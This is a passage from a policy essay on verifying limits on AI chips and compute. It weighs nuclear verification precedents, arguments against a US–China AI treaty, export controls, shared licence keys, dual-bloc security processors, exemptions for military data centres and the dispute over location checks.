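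The strongest version of each kind of nuclear verification system has had no known major failure. However, only a few serious violations are known to have been attempted, and the record would not include any that went undiscovered. Baker concludes that the foreseeable obstacles to verifying AI chips could become no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. This depends on developing secure, affordable checks that preserve privacy, and on setting up an incomplete system early so that governments can close its gaps later. Baker acknowledges that states worry less about AI than about nuclear weapons and will tolerate less inconvenience. The checks are still mostly prototypes, so the nuclear comparison gives a reason to develop them but can't show that states will accept them.

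### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would sign an agreement intending to break it. They expect American courts and companies to enforce the rules at home, while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese developers ignore them. They also argue that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. Instead, they want the United States to deny its rivals chips, tools and expertise as broadly as possible.

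The paper's technical argument is that AI cannot be counted like missiles, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any difference an inspector could see. According to a disclosure in the paper, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument. This is a good objection to a treaty on the uses of AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training, which requires many chips running for a long time. The paper lists GPU-hours among the things inspectors cannot check, but power meters and signed counters can measure them, though not yet reliably against a state determined to cheat.

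Export controls have much the same problem. As evidence of weak enforcement, Dodge and Hochberg cite servers allegedly diverted through Singapore and Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. But these were failures of the unilateral controls they want to expand. A government that wants to deny chips to China also needs to know where the chips are.

Detecting a treaty violation does not always stop it. The Allies knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not stop it. More recently, the United States detected that Russia had developed a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. It made the accusation public in 2014, but Russia kept the missile, and the treaty ended in 2019. A chip that physically enforced a limit would depend less on political will and would bind a government that ignores its own laws as firmly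 as one that obeys them, but this is also the kind of function that states fear most.

### Terms that might be acceptable

The Chip Security Act applies to exported chips and exempts those inside the United States. Under a reciprocal agreement, the United States and China would both fit the same function to their own chips. American companies own far more of the world's AI computing power than Chinese companies do, so they would have to open far more of it to inspection, and the US government could well be more reluctant than China's to agree.

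States have accepted arms control without full reciprocity before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, which also accept more thorough inspections. In return, the states without weapons got help with civilian nuclear energy and some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build nuclear weapons either. China is unlikely to accept the weaker position in a similar bargain over AI.

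Sharing the licence keys among several governments would reduce the fear that one of them could shut down the chips. However, nobody could trust the keys without trusting the device that checks them. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body adopt an interim standard based on existing technology, then review or replace it. They prefer open designs but warn that publishing them is not enough. The American standard Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, was public when researchers pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose its constants might be able to predict its output. Many people suspect the NSA arranged this. Companies kept using the standard for years. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that designers from both sides work together and justify every choice to each other.

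If two blocs could not work together, each could build its own security processor to the same specification, and every chip would contain one of each. The chip would lock unless their outputs matched, so neither bloc could falsify a result alone. To protect the circuit that compares the outputs, each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one placed inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think doubling the security hardware might be affordable if it raised the extra cost from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent. Other countries could trust the result as long as they did not expect the two blocs to conspire.

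Requiring the two blocs' processors to agree protects well against forged evidence but poorly against sabotage. Either bloc could stop a chip by making its own processor give a wrong answer, which is the kind of remote shutdown Beijing complained about. If the processors only certified results, a mismatch could void the certificate and leave the chip running. Early versions would probably be easier to accept if they could not stop the chip.

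A rule could also exempt military data centres. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised weapon states open some civilian facilities to inspectors and keep military ones closed. The size of an exemption for chips would have to depend on the compute limit being enforced. At 40 per cent utilisation, a military site with 79 uninspected H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, while reaching 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take 79,000. An exemption for a few thousand chips is therefore compatible with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but it would let a site exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP within weeks.

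Finally, a supplier can offer chips to states that accept the function. The Gulf deals suggest that this works for buyers with few alternatives. Dodge and Hochberg cite a discouraging precedent, the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s. It offered nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, but some of the equipment and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. A built-in function might make a promise of peaceful use easier to enforce, because a supplier can build a licence check into a chip but can't control how engineers use their training.

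The H200 sales show how easily the details of an offer can undermine it. The Trump administration routed the chips from Taiwan through the United States so that it could collect a quarter of the revenue without imposing an illegal export fee. An independent laboratory there also had to test them. According to Business Standard, officials in Beijing worried that someone might tamper with the chips on the way. Testing them in a third country with Chinese engineers present might have avoided this concern, although Beijing would still have had its own industry to protect.

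### Functions imposed and functions agreed

A location check under the Chip Security Act and one under a treaty could use the same signed reply and landmark servers, but for different purposes. The Act's check exists to keep chips out of China, so China gains nothing by tolerating it. Under a treaty, China would get information it wanted about American chips.

Some evidence suggests that imposing the function makes an agreement harder. The CAC cited the American proposals as a reason for its summons, and Chinese officials who had told the public that tracking was a threat would have to explain why a similar device was safe if they agreed to one. Imposed controls also give buyers a reason to buy chips without them. As China gets more of its computing from Huawei, American rules can reach fewer of the chips in China, and any agreement depends more on Beijing's consent. The US government also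 has less reason to offer anything in return for a function it can impose.

The damage is easy to exaggerate. China was pursuing self-reliance in chips long before anyone proposed tracking them, and a treaty would have needed its consent anyway to cover Huawei's chips. The two governments also kept talking despite the dispute. Trump and President Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen in November 2026, with both AI and export controls expected to be on the agenda. Export rules could even help by funding the landmark servers, exposing flaws in the software and giving engineers some years of experience. Baker's history of strong systems growing out of weak ones supports this, with the important difference that the inspected states had agreed to most of the early nuclear systems.

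How strongly other states resist depends largely on what the exporting state builds. If the function only returns a signed reply, and its code is public, foreign engineers can confirm how little it does, and a later treaty could adopt it with different landmarks and a different list of permitted places. A function that lets anyone holding keys in Washington stop the chip would confirm what Yuyuan Tantian told its readers in 2025. The United States could also require the same location check for chips in its own data centres. This would do little to prevent smuggling, but American diplomats could then ask China to accept a check that the United States already used.
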